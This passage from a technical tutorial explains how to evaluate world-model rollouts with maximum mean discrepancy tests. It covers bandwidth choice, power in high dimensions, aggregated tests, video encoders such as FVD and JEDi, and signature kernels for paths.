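h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The evaluator generates a series of random weights W₁, W₂, … that average zero and in which neighbouring weights are similar. Multiplying each h(i, j) by WᵢWⱼ and averaging gives one simulated value of the noise, and repeating this with many series of weights gives a threshold. Because neighbouring states get similar weights, the states in a long stretch on one side of the corridor are weighted alike, and the simulated noise varies about as much as the real noise. If the observed and predicted series differ in length, each gets its own set of weights, with the set's average subtracted. The evaluator has to choose how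 long the weights stay similar, which should be longer than the system's memory.

The theory requires the dependence within each series to fade quickly enough over time. It also requires the two series to be independent of each other, which they are not if every rollout starts from a state in the observed record.

If the log contains many separate runs, an evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by treating each run as one sample and shuffling whole runs. Cutting runs into segments increases the number of samples more than the amount of information. When choosing their training settings, Ko and colleagues considered 50 trajectories too few for a reliable distance, so they cut each into ten segments and compared the 500 end points. End points from the same run are not necessarily independent, so these 500 may provide less information than 500 independent samples.

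### Few observed trajectories, many simulated ones

The noise depends on 1/m + 1/n, so when observed trajectories are scarce, extra rollouts help only until the observed sample's 1/m term dominates. In the example where the model sends 70% of robots to the right, 100 observed and 100 generated routes give a power of about 80%. With 10,000 generated routes and still 100 observed routes, the power is above 95%, and further rollouts would add almost nothing.

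Andrès and colleagues studied this situation for insurers, who simulate thousands of possible paths for share prices and inflation but have only a few decades of history. Insurers commonly check only the distribution of one-year changes, so the study compared processes for which this distribution was the same or nearly the same but the paths within the year differed. Each path had 13 monthly values.

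In one experiment, Andrès and colleagues drew both samples from fractional Brownian motion, a random process whose Hurst parameter sets how rough the paths are. Ordinary Brownian motion has a Hurst parameter of 0.5, and lower values give rougher paths. The small sample, representing historical data, had a value of 0.1 and the 1,000 simulated paths had 0.2, or these values were swapped. The MMD used a signature kernel, which describes a path by features grouped into orders. The researchers ran each test 1,000 times, with a threshold that a perfect model exceeds 1% of the time. The table shows the test's power when the kernel used features of only one order.

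| Paths in the small sample | Power, order 2 | Power, order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 9.7% |
| 150 | 100% | 9.6% |

Twenty paths are nearly enough with the order 2 features, but with the order 3 features, 150 paths are no better than 10. The order 3 features average zero for both processes, so their mean embeddings are equal and there is no true difference to detect, however many paths are used. Using 5,000 simulated paths instead of 1,000 gave essentially the same results. With 30 paths in the small sample, this increase lowers 1/m + 1/n only from 0.0343 to 0.0335.

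Andrès and colleagues calculated the threshold from the fixed distribution that N times MMD² approaches when the two distributions are equal. They estimated this fixed distribution from the eigenvalues of the centred similarity matrix and simulated 10,000 values from it. This was faster than shuffling, and about 1% of perfect models failed in their experiments, as intended.

They then cut real records into one-year paths, 22 for the volatility of the S&P 500 share index and 72 for US inflation since 1950. They fitted two models to each record, and all four passed a standard test of the changes over one year. The MMD test rejected a volatility model driven by ordinary Brownian motion and an inflation model with independent monthly changes, both with p-values that rounded to 0.0000. It did not reject a rougher volatility model (p = 0.24) or an inflation model that switches between calm and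 high-inflation periods (p = 0.70).

The test treats the years as independent, but high inflation lasted through most of the 1970s. Such dependence tends to make the observed MMD² too large, so the p-values of the rejected models are probably somewhat too small. The dependence doesn't explain why the other two models passed. In the simulations, 20 paths were enough to distinguish a Hurst parameter of 0.1 from 0.2 nearly every time, so with 22 years of volatility the test would probably have detected an error of that size in the rougher model. It could have missed a smaller one.

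## How does the kernel decide which errors are seen?

With a given kernel, the number of trajectories a test needs is roughly proportional to 1/MMD². Changing the kernel changes both MMD² and its noise, so an error that is obvious with one kernel can take thousands more trajectories to detect with another. Every Gaussian example so far used a bandwidth of σ = 1. The table shows the ±1 example with σ = 0.1 and σ = 10.

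| Model's prediction | MMD², σ = 0.1 | MMD², σ = 1 | MMD², σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.5 | 0.355 | 0.00007 |
| Always +1 | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.0099 |
| Bell curve, mean 0, variance 1 | 0.449 | 0.044 | 0.000000007 |
| −1 or +1, equal chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, so only the correct model has an MMD of exactly 0. But the bandwidth can change how the wrong models rank. For example, when the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability and σ = 0.1, always predicting +1 gives a third of the squared MMD of always predicting 0, because +1 sometimes occurs and 0 never does. With σ = 10, always predicting +1 gives a squared MMD more than a hundred times larger than always predicting 0.

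At σ = 0.1, two points that are 1 apart have a similarity of exp(−50), which is practically zero. Models that always predict 0, 0.5 or 1,000 all get 1.5, so their misses count as equally bad.

At σ = 10, any two outcomes or predictions have a similarity between 0.98 and 1, so MMD² is tiny. The noise also shrinks, but by less. With 100 observed and 100 generated samples, the biased estimate for a perfect model averages 0.0002, nearly three times the true MMD² of the model that always predicts 0. At σ = 1, the estimate for a perfect model averages 0.0086, while the true MMD² of the model that always predicts 0 is 0.355, so the error is easy to detect.

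The ±1 example does not show the main danger of a narrow kernel, because its outcomes have no random variation around −1 and +1. Suppose a route consists of 24 numbers, each varying independently around its bundle's centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. If σ is also 0.1, two routes from the same bundle have an average similarity of (1/√3)²⁴, or about 0.000002. Observed routes then have almost no similarity to each other or to the generated routes, so a model that sends every robot to the right, when half should go left, gets an MMD² of only about 0.000001. With σ = 0.5, the same model gets about 0.2.

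### What a wide kernel measures

A series expansion shows what happens as the bandwidth grows. For two samples a distance r apart, the Gaussian kernel is

exp(−r² / (2σ²)) = 1 − r²/(2σ²) + r⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

Each of the three average similarities in MMD² can be expanded in this way. The leading 1s cancel. In the next term, the average squared distance between two observed trajectories is 2V(p), where V is the total variance, and between two generated ones it is 2V(q). Between an observed and a generated trajectory it is V(p) + V(q) + ‖m(p) − m(q)‖², where m is the mean trajectory. The variances cancel as well, which leaves

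MMD² ≈ ‖m(p) − m(q)‖² / σ²

If the means are equal, the first term that survives is

MMD² ≈ [ (V(p) − V(q))² + 2‖C(p) − C(q)‖² ] / (4σ⁴)

where C is the covariance matrix and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of its entries. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, derive the second formula for bell curves, but the same algebra works for any two distributions with equal means and finite fourth moments. For the model that always predicts 0, the variances are 1 and 0, so the formula gives 3/(4 × 10⁴) = 0.000075 at σ = 10, against the exact 0.000074.

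Errors in the mean therefore contribute to the squared MMD at order 1/σ², and errors in the spread only at order 1/σ⁴. Errors in finer features, such as the gap between the two routes, appear only at higher powers of 1/σ, which is why the bell curve's value is so small. A very wide Gaussian kernel is in effect a linear kernel, which gave a perfect score to the path through the obstacle.

Polynomial kernels have a similar decomposition that holds exactly. The cubic kernel, common in image evaluation, is (1 + x·y/d)³ for samples of d numbers. Its MMD² is

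(3/d) ‖ΔM₁‖² + (3/d²) ‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³) ‖ΔM₃‖²

where ΔM₁ is the difference between the means, ΔM₂ the difference between the average products of two coordinates, and ΔM₃ the difference between the average products of three. In the ±1 example, always predicting 0 gives 3 and always predicting +1 gives 4. The bell curve gives exactly 0, because its first three moments match those of the outcomes. More samples can't reveal that error.

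Judging by its weights, the cubic kernel seems to favour the mean over the spread when d is large, because the second term has an extra factor of 1/d. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn against relying too much on the weights, since the size of the moments and the noise also matter, so they measured the effect instead.

### The median heuristic

The usual way to avoid both extremes is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of samples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why.

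Evaluators often set σ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled observed and generated samples, which makes the kernel depend on the model. If half of the pool comes from the model that always predicts 0, the median distance is 1, so σ = 1. For the model that always predicts +1, five eighths of the pairs in the pool coincide, so the median is 0 and the kernel is undefined. Real trajectories rarely coincide, but rollouts that spread too widely still widen the kernel used to evaluate them. When ranking several models, it is safer to calculate the median once, from the observed trajectories, and use it for every model.

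The median heuristic works badly when the error has a different scale from the overall variation, as Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) explain in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. Suppose robots cross a large site and the median distance between two routes is 20 metres, while passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right changes a route by half a metre. With σ = 20, the left-hand and right-hand versions of a route have a similarity of 0.9997, so a model could predict the wrong side every time and barely change the MMD.

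The scale of each coordinate matters for the same reason. If routes spread out over time, so that the last step varies ten times as much as the first, the last step contributes about a hundred times as much to the squared distance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation among the observed trajectories makes their contributions roughly equal, but this rescaling is also a choice of kernel.

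### Power in high dimensions

The bound on the noise in MMD² doesn't depend on dimension, but MMD² itself can shrink as the dimension grows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, show that the test loses power when this happens.

The argument by Reddi and colleagues depends on what should stay the same as dimensions are added. Some earlier experiments shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so the total difference between the distributions grew with the dimension, and power stayed high. Reddi and colleagues instead keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, for example by shifting only one coordinate. The problem is then equally hard for a test that uses the exact distributions, however many dimensions there are.

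For two normal distributions that differ by such a shift, the power of the MMD test fell as the dimension d grew, at every bandwidth tested from 1 to d. The median heuristic did best. Its bandwidth grows like √d because the distance between two samples does, and MMD² then shrinks like 1/d. If the distributions differ only in the variance of one coordinate, MMD² shrinks like 1/d². With a bandwidth that grows more slowly than √d, it shrinks exponentially. The median heuristic isn't always best, though. For Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, MMD² shrank like 1/d with a bandwidth proportional to d, but exponentially with the median heuristic's bandwidth.

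The robot's route has 24 coordinates and the copper trajectory in the molecular simulation had 6,480. If the coordinates were independent with variance 1 and a model shifted one of them by 1, the Gaussian MMD² at the median bandwidth would be about 0.012 for the route and 0.00005 for the copper trajectory. The noise in the estimate also falls as the number of coordinates d grows, but only like 1/√d, so detecting the shift in the copper trajectory would take roughly 16 times as many samples.

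Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study which differences between distributions can be detected when the dimension grows without limit and the sample size stays small or grows more slowly. The squared distance between two sample points is a sum over coordinates, and with many coordinates it stays close to its average, which depends only on the means and total variances. Over this narrow range of distances, the kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance, so the energy distance and the MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel mainly respond to differences in means and total variance.

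Zhu and Shao also study the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The corresponding energy distance is the sum of the energy distances for the separate coordinates, so it responds to any difference in the distribution of a single coordinate. It can't detect errors in how coordinates vary together, which is a weakness in low dimensions. In high dimensions the other distances lose most of that ability too, and the ℓ1 distance has the advantage of detecting differences in the shape of a coordinate's distribution that they miss. If every coordinate has the right distribution but the coordinates depend on each other in the wrong way, all of these tests lose power.

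For trajectories this would defeat the purpose of comparing whole paths. But the theory assumes weak dependence between coordinates, an assumption that trajectories often violate. A robot's choice of left or right affects its position at every later step, so distances between routes don't cluster near one value. The energy distance on whole trajectories detected the branch switching in Huang's benchmark. The loss of power is more likely for errors in the fine wobble, where successive steps are closer to independent.

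### An experiment with known changes

Theory for infinite dimensions doesn't establish what a given kernel detects with a given sample. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested this in October 2026 on two popular measures, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the cubic kernel, and the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), which uses a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic. Both compare embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained network computes from each image or sound. The data were written music, audio clips and images, not trajectories, so the detection rates below don't transfer to a forecasting benchmark.

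They used five embedding spaces with 128 to 2,048 dimensions. In each run they drew two separate samples of 780 points from the same collection and changed one of them in one of three ways:

- a mean shift, which moves every point by the same vector, a tenth as long as the cloud's radius (the square root of its total variance);
- a contraction, which moves every point a tenth of the way towards the mean;
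- a rotation about the mean, which preserves the mean and the total variance but changes which coordinates vary together.

To make the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which the rotation moved the distribution at least as far as the mean shift did, measured by a version of the Wasserstein distance. They then ran a permutation test at the 5% level with 500 shuffles, usually 20 times per setting. The table shows in how many runs the test detected the change, with the range over the five spaces.

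| Change to one sample | Gaussian kernel, median heuristic | Cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 3 of 20 | At most 3 of 20 |
| Mean shift | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Contraction | 20 of 20 | 0 to 6 of 20 |
| Rotation | 1 to 4 of 20 | 0 to 3 of 20 |

Both kernels always detected the mean shift, but they flagged the rotation hardly more often than they flagged unchanged samples. In the units that researchers publish, the rotation changed KID and KAD by less than one standard deviation of the noise floor, while the mean shift changed them by 9 to 29 standard deviations. This agrees with the expansions, in which the median bandwidth is wide enough for the mean to dominate. A change in total variance is still detectable, but a change only in the covariances between coordinates is too small to distinguish from noise.

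More samples helped the Gaussian kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski repeated the test on CIFAR-10 images, with a rotation matched exactly to the mean shift. They tried the two defaults, a narrow Gaussian kernel whose σ² is 0.05 times the median squared distance, and MMDAgg, a test that combines many kernels.

| Samples a side | Gaussian, median heuristic | Cubic | Narrow Gaussian | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
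| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not run |

With the bandwidth set by the median heuristic, MMD needed 10,000 samples to detect the rotation in every run, far more than most collections of observed trajectories contain. The cubic kernel did not detect it reliably at any sample size tested, even though its exact MMD² includes a term for the covariance.

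The best kernel for detecting the rotation depended on the embedding. In music and audio, the narrow Gaussian kernel detected it in all 20 runs with 780 samples per side, but narrowing the bandwidth further, to 0.01 times the median squared distance, reduced detection of the mean shift to at most 4 of 20 runs. On image features with 780 samples per side, no Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in much more than half of the runs. A Laplace kernel based on the ℓ1 distance detected it in all 20, compared with 5 for the same kernel with the Euclidean distance. This fits Zhu and Shao's theory, but the advantage disappeared when the features were reduced to their 64 leading principal components, so using the ℓ1 distance isn't a general solution either.

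MMDAgg detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs in all five spaces, without anyone choosing the right kernel in advance. It took about 16 times as long as a single kernel. On one processor, a test with 780 samples per side took 10 seconds instead of 0.8, and one with 10,000 took 24 minutes instead of 1.5. For most world models, this takes little compute compared with generating the rollouts.

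Even MMDAgg missed some changes. The researchers removed half of one cluster of points, choosing the cluster whose loss moved the mean least, and no method reliably detected this in any of the five spaces. In the music embeddings, moving 2% of the points was detected in at most 2 of 20 runs.

An evaluator of trajectories can copy the design by splitting the observed trajectories into two sets, altering one in a way that matters, and checking whether the chosen kernel detects the change at the available sample size. Swapping the second halves of routes between robots is a useful alteration because it keeps the distribution at every step and breaks only the link between early and late steps. If the test can't detect that change, a low MMD is weak evidence that a model's rollouts have the right link between early and late steps.

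### Ways to choose a kernel

In the same study, the choice of bandwidth also changed which of two audio generators looked better. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used the VGGish embedding to compare clips from MusicGen and Stable Audio with real recordings. Stable Audio was closer in 19 of 20 subsamples with the median bandwidth, but MusicGen was closer in all 20 with the narrow one, and there is no way to tell from the data which ranking is right.

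One response is to add kernels with several bandwidths. MMD² is linear in the kernel, so the MMD² of the average kernel is the average of the separate values, and a mixture that includes one characteristic kernel is characteristic. However, the kernels don't contribute equally to the result. Averaging the three bandwidths in the ±1 table gives 0.618 for always predicting 0 and 0.314 for always predicting +1. The wide kernel contributes almost nothing, so the narrow one determines which prediction scores better.

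Another option is to report the largest MMD over a range of bandwidths. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) did this for the Lorenz system, with Gaussian bandwidths from 0.1 to 50. It compared three neural networks that predict the next small change in the state, then use their own predictions as input for later steps.

| Network | Largest MMD over the bandwidths |
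|---|---|
| Single prediction, trained on squared error | 0.0225 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.00081 |
| Mixture of bell curves with a recurrent memory | 0.00038 |

The first network's orbits were too large because it averaged over incompatible changes. The plain mixture was 27 times better by this measure but became too noisy over long rollouts. Only the recurrent version reproduced the shape of the attractor. The networks are close in size, and the recurrent one is the smallest, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gains.

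The MMD formula printed in Guilhoto and colleagues' paper lacks the factor 2 on the cross term. At σ = 50, nearly all points on the attractor count as similar, so this formula would give even a perfect model a value above 0.5. The published values must therefore come from the correct version. The paper applies MMD to clouds of positions, not whole paths, so the metric measures only how often trajectories visit each region.

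Taking the maximum protects against a poor choice of bandwidth, but the largest of many noisy estimates is biased upwards, so a perfect model gets a positive value on average even if each estimate is unbiased. A permutation test has to take the maximum again in every shuffle to allow for this. The bandwidth that gives the largest MMD² is also not necessarily the one that best separates a real difference from noise because, as Sutherland and colleagues point out, maximising MMD² ignores its variance.

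They propose to maximise the power of the test instead. In large samples, this is nearly the same as maximising

MMD² / √Var

where Var is the variance of the estimate of MMD². The kernel may contain a neural network with many parameters, since applying any function to the samples before a standard kernel gives another valid kernel. It may also give each coordinate its own bandwidth. The coordinates that keep a meaningful bandwidth after training then show where the distributions differ, which for trajectories could be a particular time step.

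The data used to choose the kernel can't also be used for the test. A flexible enough kernel can separate any two finite samples, including two from the same distribution, just as an unrestricted search over continuous functions can. Sutherland and colleagues therefore split the data into a training set for choosing the kernel and a test set for computing the p-value. When observed trajectories are scarce, this leaves few for each set. A learned kernel also adapts to one model's errors, so the MMD values for two models come from different kernels and can't be used to rank the models.

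Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, introduced MMDAgg to avoid splitting the data. It runs a test at each of many bandwidths on all the data and rejects the model if any test does. Each test is made stricter so that a perfect model is rejected at most 5% of the time, and they prove that this limit holds at any sample size. Adding kernels did not noticeably reduce power in their experiments, even with 12,000 of them. Several later methods also combine kernels. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the estimates from several kernels into one statistic and derives how they vary together, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) found that combining kernels can raise power considerably.

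An aggregated test is a good default for deciding whether a model differs from the observed data at all. Its p-value depends on the sample size, so it doesn't measure how far off the model is. To rank models, an evaluator still has to fix one kernel or a short list in advance, apply it to every model, and report each value. If the order changes with the bandwidth, the models differ in what they get wrong, and reporting only one value would hide this. The energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, but it also responds mainly to means and total variance when the dimension is high. Kernels built for paths require other choices.

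### The encoder is part of the kernel

Distances between raw pixels are a poor way to compare videos, because shifting an image by a few pixels can produce a larger distance than removing a pedestrian. Evaluators therefore pass each clip through an encoder, a network that turns it into a vector of features, and compare the features. Sutherland and colleagues argue that the encoder and the kernel on its features form a single kernel on clips. That kernel is characteristic if the kernel on the features is characteristic and the encoder never gives two different clips the same features. Real encoders don't meet the second condition because they discard most of the detail in a video, and the MMD can't detect errors in what they discard.

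The most common measure for generated video is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). It uses features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, and compares only the means and covariances of the real and generated features. It would therefore give a distance of 0 between the ±1 outcomes and the bell curve. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement called JEDi. It uses features from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels, and compares the real and generated features using the MMD with a polynomial kernel.

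Luo and colleagues tested how many clips each measure needs before its value stays within 5% of the value at 5,000 clips. FVD needed 4,350 and JEDi 700 on UCF-101, a collection of human action videos, and 4,700 and 800 on a collection of hand gestures. Part of the reason is that FVD has to estimate a covariance matrix, which for I3D's 400 features contains 80,200 separate numbers. A measure that ignored most errors would also settle quickly, so a value that settles quickly isn't necessarily sensitive. The cubic kernel in Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's study, which belongs to the same family as JEDi's, missed most changes other than a shift of the mean, but they did not test V-JEPA features.

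Luo and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips with different kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, warping and random bright or dark pixels, and asked which looked better. Twenty people judged each comparison. JEDi's agreement with them was 34% higher than FVD's on average. Most of the gain came from the encoder, since every distance computed on V-JEPA features agreed with people better than those computed on I3D features. FVD, which uses I3D features, was even slightly lower for slightly blurred clips than for clean ones (68.1 against 69.0), while JEDi correctly rose from 0.017 to 0.038.

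The survey was small, with 24 source videos, and raters agreed in 84% of cases on human actions but only 54% on footage of skies. It also measured visual quality, which can be high even when a world model's video shows a robot driving through an obstacle. JEDi's advantage over FVD was smaller on video produced by generative models. Both metrics correctly ordered three text-to-video models that people had rated as worst, middling and best of ten, but JEDi needed 100 to 300 clips for a stable value and FVD needed 600 to 900.

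Many world models use their own encoder to compress each observation into a latent state, a vector of learned features, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Computing the MMD between predicted latent states and those encoded from the real observations is convenient. It can be useful for tracking one model while its encoder stays fixed, but not for comparing that model with others.

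The most obvious problem is scale. Dividing an encoder's outputs by ten has the same effect on a Gaussian kernel as multiplying the bandwidth by ten. The model that always predicts 0 would improve from 0.355 to 0.00007 without predicting any better. The median heuristic would correct for this, but not every kernel adapts to scale. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the typical size of x·y/d, the quantity inside the cubic kernel, was 0.04 in one audio embedding and about 20,000 in another, so KID values from the two can't be compared.

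Rescaling can't restore information that the encoder has dropped. An encoder trained together with a predictor can make prediction easier by discarding whatever is hard to predict. If it drops the robot's sideways position, the left and right routes have the same latent states, and a model that can't predict which way robots go can still get an MMD of 0. A model that keeps the sideways position but predicts it slightly wrong would get a worse MMD, even though it would be far more useful for steering. In the extreme case, an encoder that maps every observation to the same point gives any predictor a perfect score.

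A fair comparison needs one space for all the models, chosen before anyone sees the results. If the models can decode their predictions into images, the evaluator can encode all the images with the same independent encoder. If the observations include physical quantities such as positions and speeds, it is better to compare those directly, because an error of half a metre is easy to interpret. For a model without a decoder, the evaluator can train a small network to read those quantities from its latent states, but that network's errors then count against the model.

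## What does a kernel made for paths add?

A Gaussian kernel on whole trajectories ignores which time steps are neighbours. Suppose a robot drives straight except for a swerve of size 1 that lasts only for step 5. A predicted trajectory with the same swerve at step 6 is √2 away from the observed one, and so is a prediction with the swerve at step 12, so the kernel gives both predictions the same similarity to the observed trajectory.

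The kernel also needs trajectories with the same number of recorded positions, because Euclidean distance is not defined between a route with 12 positions and one with 20. Chevyrev and Oberhauser (2018), in *Signature Moments to Characterize Laws of Stochastic Processes*, point out that the number and timing of observations in real recordings often vary between samples. An evaluator can interpolate every route onto a common grid, but the choice of grid then affects the result. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the squared distance between two smooth routes, which has the same effect on the kernel as dividing the bandwidth by √2.

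Signature kernels avoid both problems because they compare paths through features that depend on the order of movements, not on how many points represent the path.

### Iterated integrals

Join the successive positions of a trajectory with straight lines, so that it becomes a continuous path with coordinates X¹ and X². The signature of the path is an infinite list of features arranged in levels. Level 1 contains the total change in each coordinate:

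Sⁱ = ∫ dXⁱ = Xⁱ(end) − Xⁱ(start)

Level 2 has one feature for each ordered pair of coordinates. It adds up the products of a small movement in coordinate i and a later small movement in coordinate j:

Sⁱʲ = ∫∫ dXⁱ(r) dXʲ(s), over all times r < s

Level m does the same for m movements in succession, so a path with d coordinates has dᵐ features at level m.

Suppose one robot drives 1 unit forward and then 1 unit left, a second drives left and then forward, and a third drives straight to the same point. Coordinate 1 is forward and coordinate 2 is left.

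| Feature | Forward, then left | Left, then forward | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S¹ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S¹¹ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| S¹² (forward before left) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| S²¹ (left before forward) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| S²² | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Level 1 is the same for all three routes because they share their start and end. At level 2, S¹² is 1 for the robot that goes forward first, since all of its forward movement comes before all of its leftward movement. Half the difference between S¹² and S²¹ is the signed area between the route and the straight line from start to end. This area is ½, −½ and 0 for the three routes. S¹¹ and S²² are each half the square of the total change in one coordinate, so they add nothing new for a single path, but their averages over many paths add information because they depend on the spread of the end points.

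Adding a point on a straight stretch changes none of these features, so a route with 12 recorded positions can be compared directly with one that has 20.

### The signature kernel

The signature kernel of two paths is the inner product of their signatures:

K(x, y) = 1 + Σᵢ Sⁱ(x)Sⁱ(y) + Σᵢⱼ Sⁱʲ(x)Sⁱʲ(y) + …

When the route that goes forward and then left is compared with itself, the sum starts 1 + 2 + 1.5 and converges to 5.197. When it is compared with the route that goes left and then forward, the sum starts 1 + 2 + 0.5 and converges to 3.559. The leading 1 in each sum is the conventional level 0 term.

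Computing the features one by one soon becomes impractical. With six coordinates, level 5 alone has 7,776 of them. One remedy is to stop at a fixed level, since the features at level m have size at most Lᵐ/m!, where L is the length of the path. The survey *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this approach and a second one that keeps every level, which Salvi, Cass and colleagues introduced in *The Signature Kernel is the solution of a Goursat PDE* (2020).

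Let k(s, t) be the kernel between the part of x up to time s and the part of y up to time t. When a path moves on by a small step dx, its signature changes by the old signature with dx appended to every feature. The inner product of two such changes is the old inner product times the inner product of the two steps. Adding up all pairs of steps gives

k(s, t) = 1 + ∫∫ k(p, q) (ẋ(p) · ẏ(q)) dp dq

where p runs up to s, q runs up to t, and the dots over x and y mean velocity. Differentiating once in s and once in t turns this into a partial differential equation:

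∂²k/∂s∂t = (ẋ(s) · ẏ(t)) k(s, t), with k = 1 when s or t is at its start

The value of k at the end of both paths is the full signature kernel, although nobody has computed a single signature.

The equation can be solved by hand for the two-legged routes. A square with the first route's time along one side and the second route's time along the other divides into quarters, one for each pair of legs. In the first quarter, one robot goes forward and the other goes left, so their velocities are perpendicular and k stays at 1. In the two neighbouring quarters, both robots move in the same direction, and k grows from 1 to 2.2796. In the last quarter, the velocities are perpendicular again, and the equation gives 2.2796 + 2.2796 − 1 = 3.559, as before.

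For longer paths a program fills in a grid with one cell for each pair of time steps. The simplest rule is

k(i+1, j+1) = k(i+1, j) + k(i, j+1) − k(i, j) + (Δxᵢ · Δyⱼ) k(i, j)

where Δxᵢ is the i-th step of x. The grid is a rectangle when the paths have different lengths, which causes no difficulty. This rule is crude on long steps. For the route compared with itself it gives 4 instead of 5.197, then 4.25 if each leg is cut in two and 4.86 if it is cut in eight. Practical software uses more accurate rules and lets the user refine the grid. *Numerical Schemes for Signature Kernels* (2025) uses the fact that the velocities are constant within a cell when the paths consist of straight pieces, and solves the equation there with a power series or by polynomial interpolation.

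For trajectories of 100 steps, each kernel evaluation fills a grid of 10,000 cells, around a hundred times the work of a Gaussian kernel. A graphics processor can compute all the cells on a diagonal at once, so the running time can grow in proportion to the path length instead of its square.

### Which processes it separates

With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum over all levels of the squared difference between the average features of the observed and the generated paths. It is zero if every average matches, but that may not mean the two distributions are equal.

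For single numbers, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on usually identify a distribution, but two distributions with heavy enough tails can share all of them. Chevyrev and Oberhauser remove this exception for both numbers and paths by shrinking each number or path x by a factor λ(x) that depends on its size. This multiplies the level-m features by λ(x)ᵐ and keeps them bounded. They prove that the averages of the shrunken features determine the distribution of any random path whose iterated integrals exist, up to one kind of ambiguity described below.

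Many evaluators use the plain kernel without this normalisation. It is still characteristic for paths in a compact set (roughly, paths of limited size and roughness), but its value grows very quickly with the size of the path. A straight path's kernel value with itself is 2.28 at length 1, 67 at length 3 and about 44 million at length 10. A single rollout that runs off course can therefore account for nearly all of the measured MMD.

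The ambiguity, called tree-like equivalence, arises because a signature leaves out speed and any excursion that the path retraces exactly. A robot that starts slowly and then speeds up has the same signature as one that drives the same route steadily. If a robot turns 1 unit left, comes back the same way and drives on, its signature is the same as if it had never turned. Ignoring speed helps in speech recognition, because people say the same word at different rates. It would be a serious fault for a world model that predicts when a pedestrian will step into the road.

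### Time, units and the static kernel

Adding time as an extra coordinate removes both ambiguities. Time always increases, so the path can't retrace itself, and a change of speed changes the path's shape. This step is essential for a single measured quantity. Without it, the level-m feature is the net change raised to the power m and divided by m!, so a calm day and a stormy day that start and end at the same temperature have identical signatures.

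Shifting a whole path by a constant still has no effect, because the features depend only on changes. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025), which applies the method to weather forecasts, therefore starts every path at zero before its first real value. A forecast that is 3 degrees too warm throughout then begins with a larger jump than the observations do.

The units matter a great deal because the kernel grows so fast. Dodson and Dutta standardise forecasts and observations with the mean and standard deviation of the observations alone. This is the right choice, since standardising each sample by its own statistics would erase errors in the average and the spread. They also divide by the square root of the number of grid points. They had no theoretical reason for this step, but without it the computation sometimes returned infinite or meaningless values. Redhead, Lee and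 colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, also standardise, and use 64-bit precision throughout for the same reason.

The third choice is the static kernel, an ordinary kernel κ that compares two single states. The evaluator replaces each state by its feature vector under κ and takes the signature of the resulting path. Salvi and colleagues show that this needs only one change to the computation. The inner product of two steps, Δxᵢ · Δyⱼ, becomes

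κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ₊₁) − κ(xᵢ, yⱼ₊₁) − κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ) + κ(xᵢ, yⱼ)

With the linear kernel, this is again the inner product. With a Gaussian kernel, it lies between −2 and 2, so distant states can't make the solution explode as easily. Dodson and Dutta found the Gaussian kernel much more stable than linear and polynomial kernels. Redhead and colleagues preferred the Laplace kernel for paths with many coordinates, and found that two Matérn kernels responded poorly to changes in correlation.

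An evaluator who uses a signature kernel therefore still has to choose a bandwidth, as well as the units of time, the scale of the path and the fineness of the grid.

### Path scaling

Multiplying both paths by √θ multiplies the contribution of level m to the kernel by θᵐ, so higher levels gain weight when θ is above 1 and lose it when θ is below 1. Changing units has the same effect. For example, converting financial returns from fractions to percent multiplies them by 100, so θ is 10,000, and a test on the same data can give a different result.

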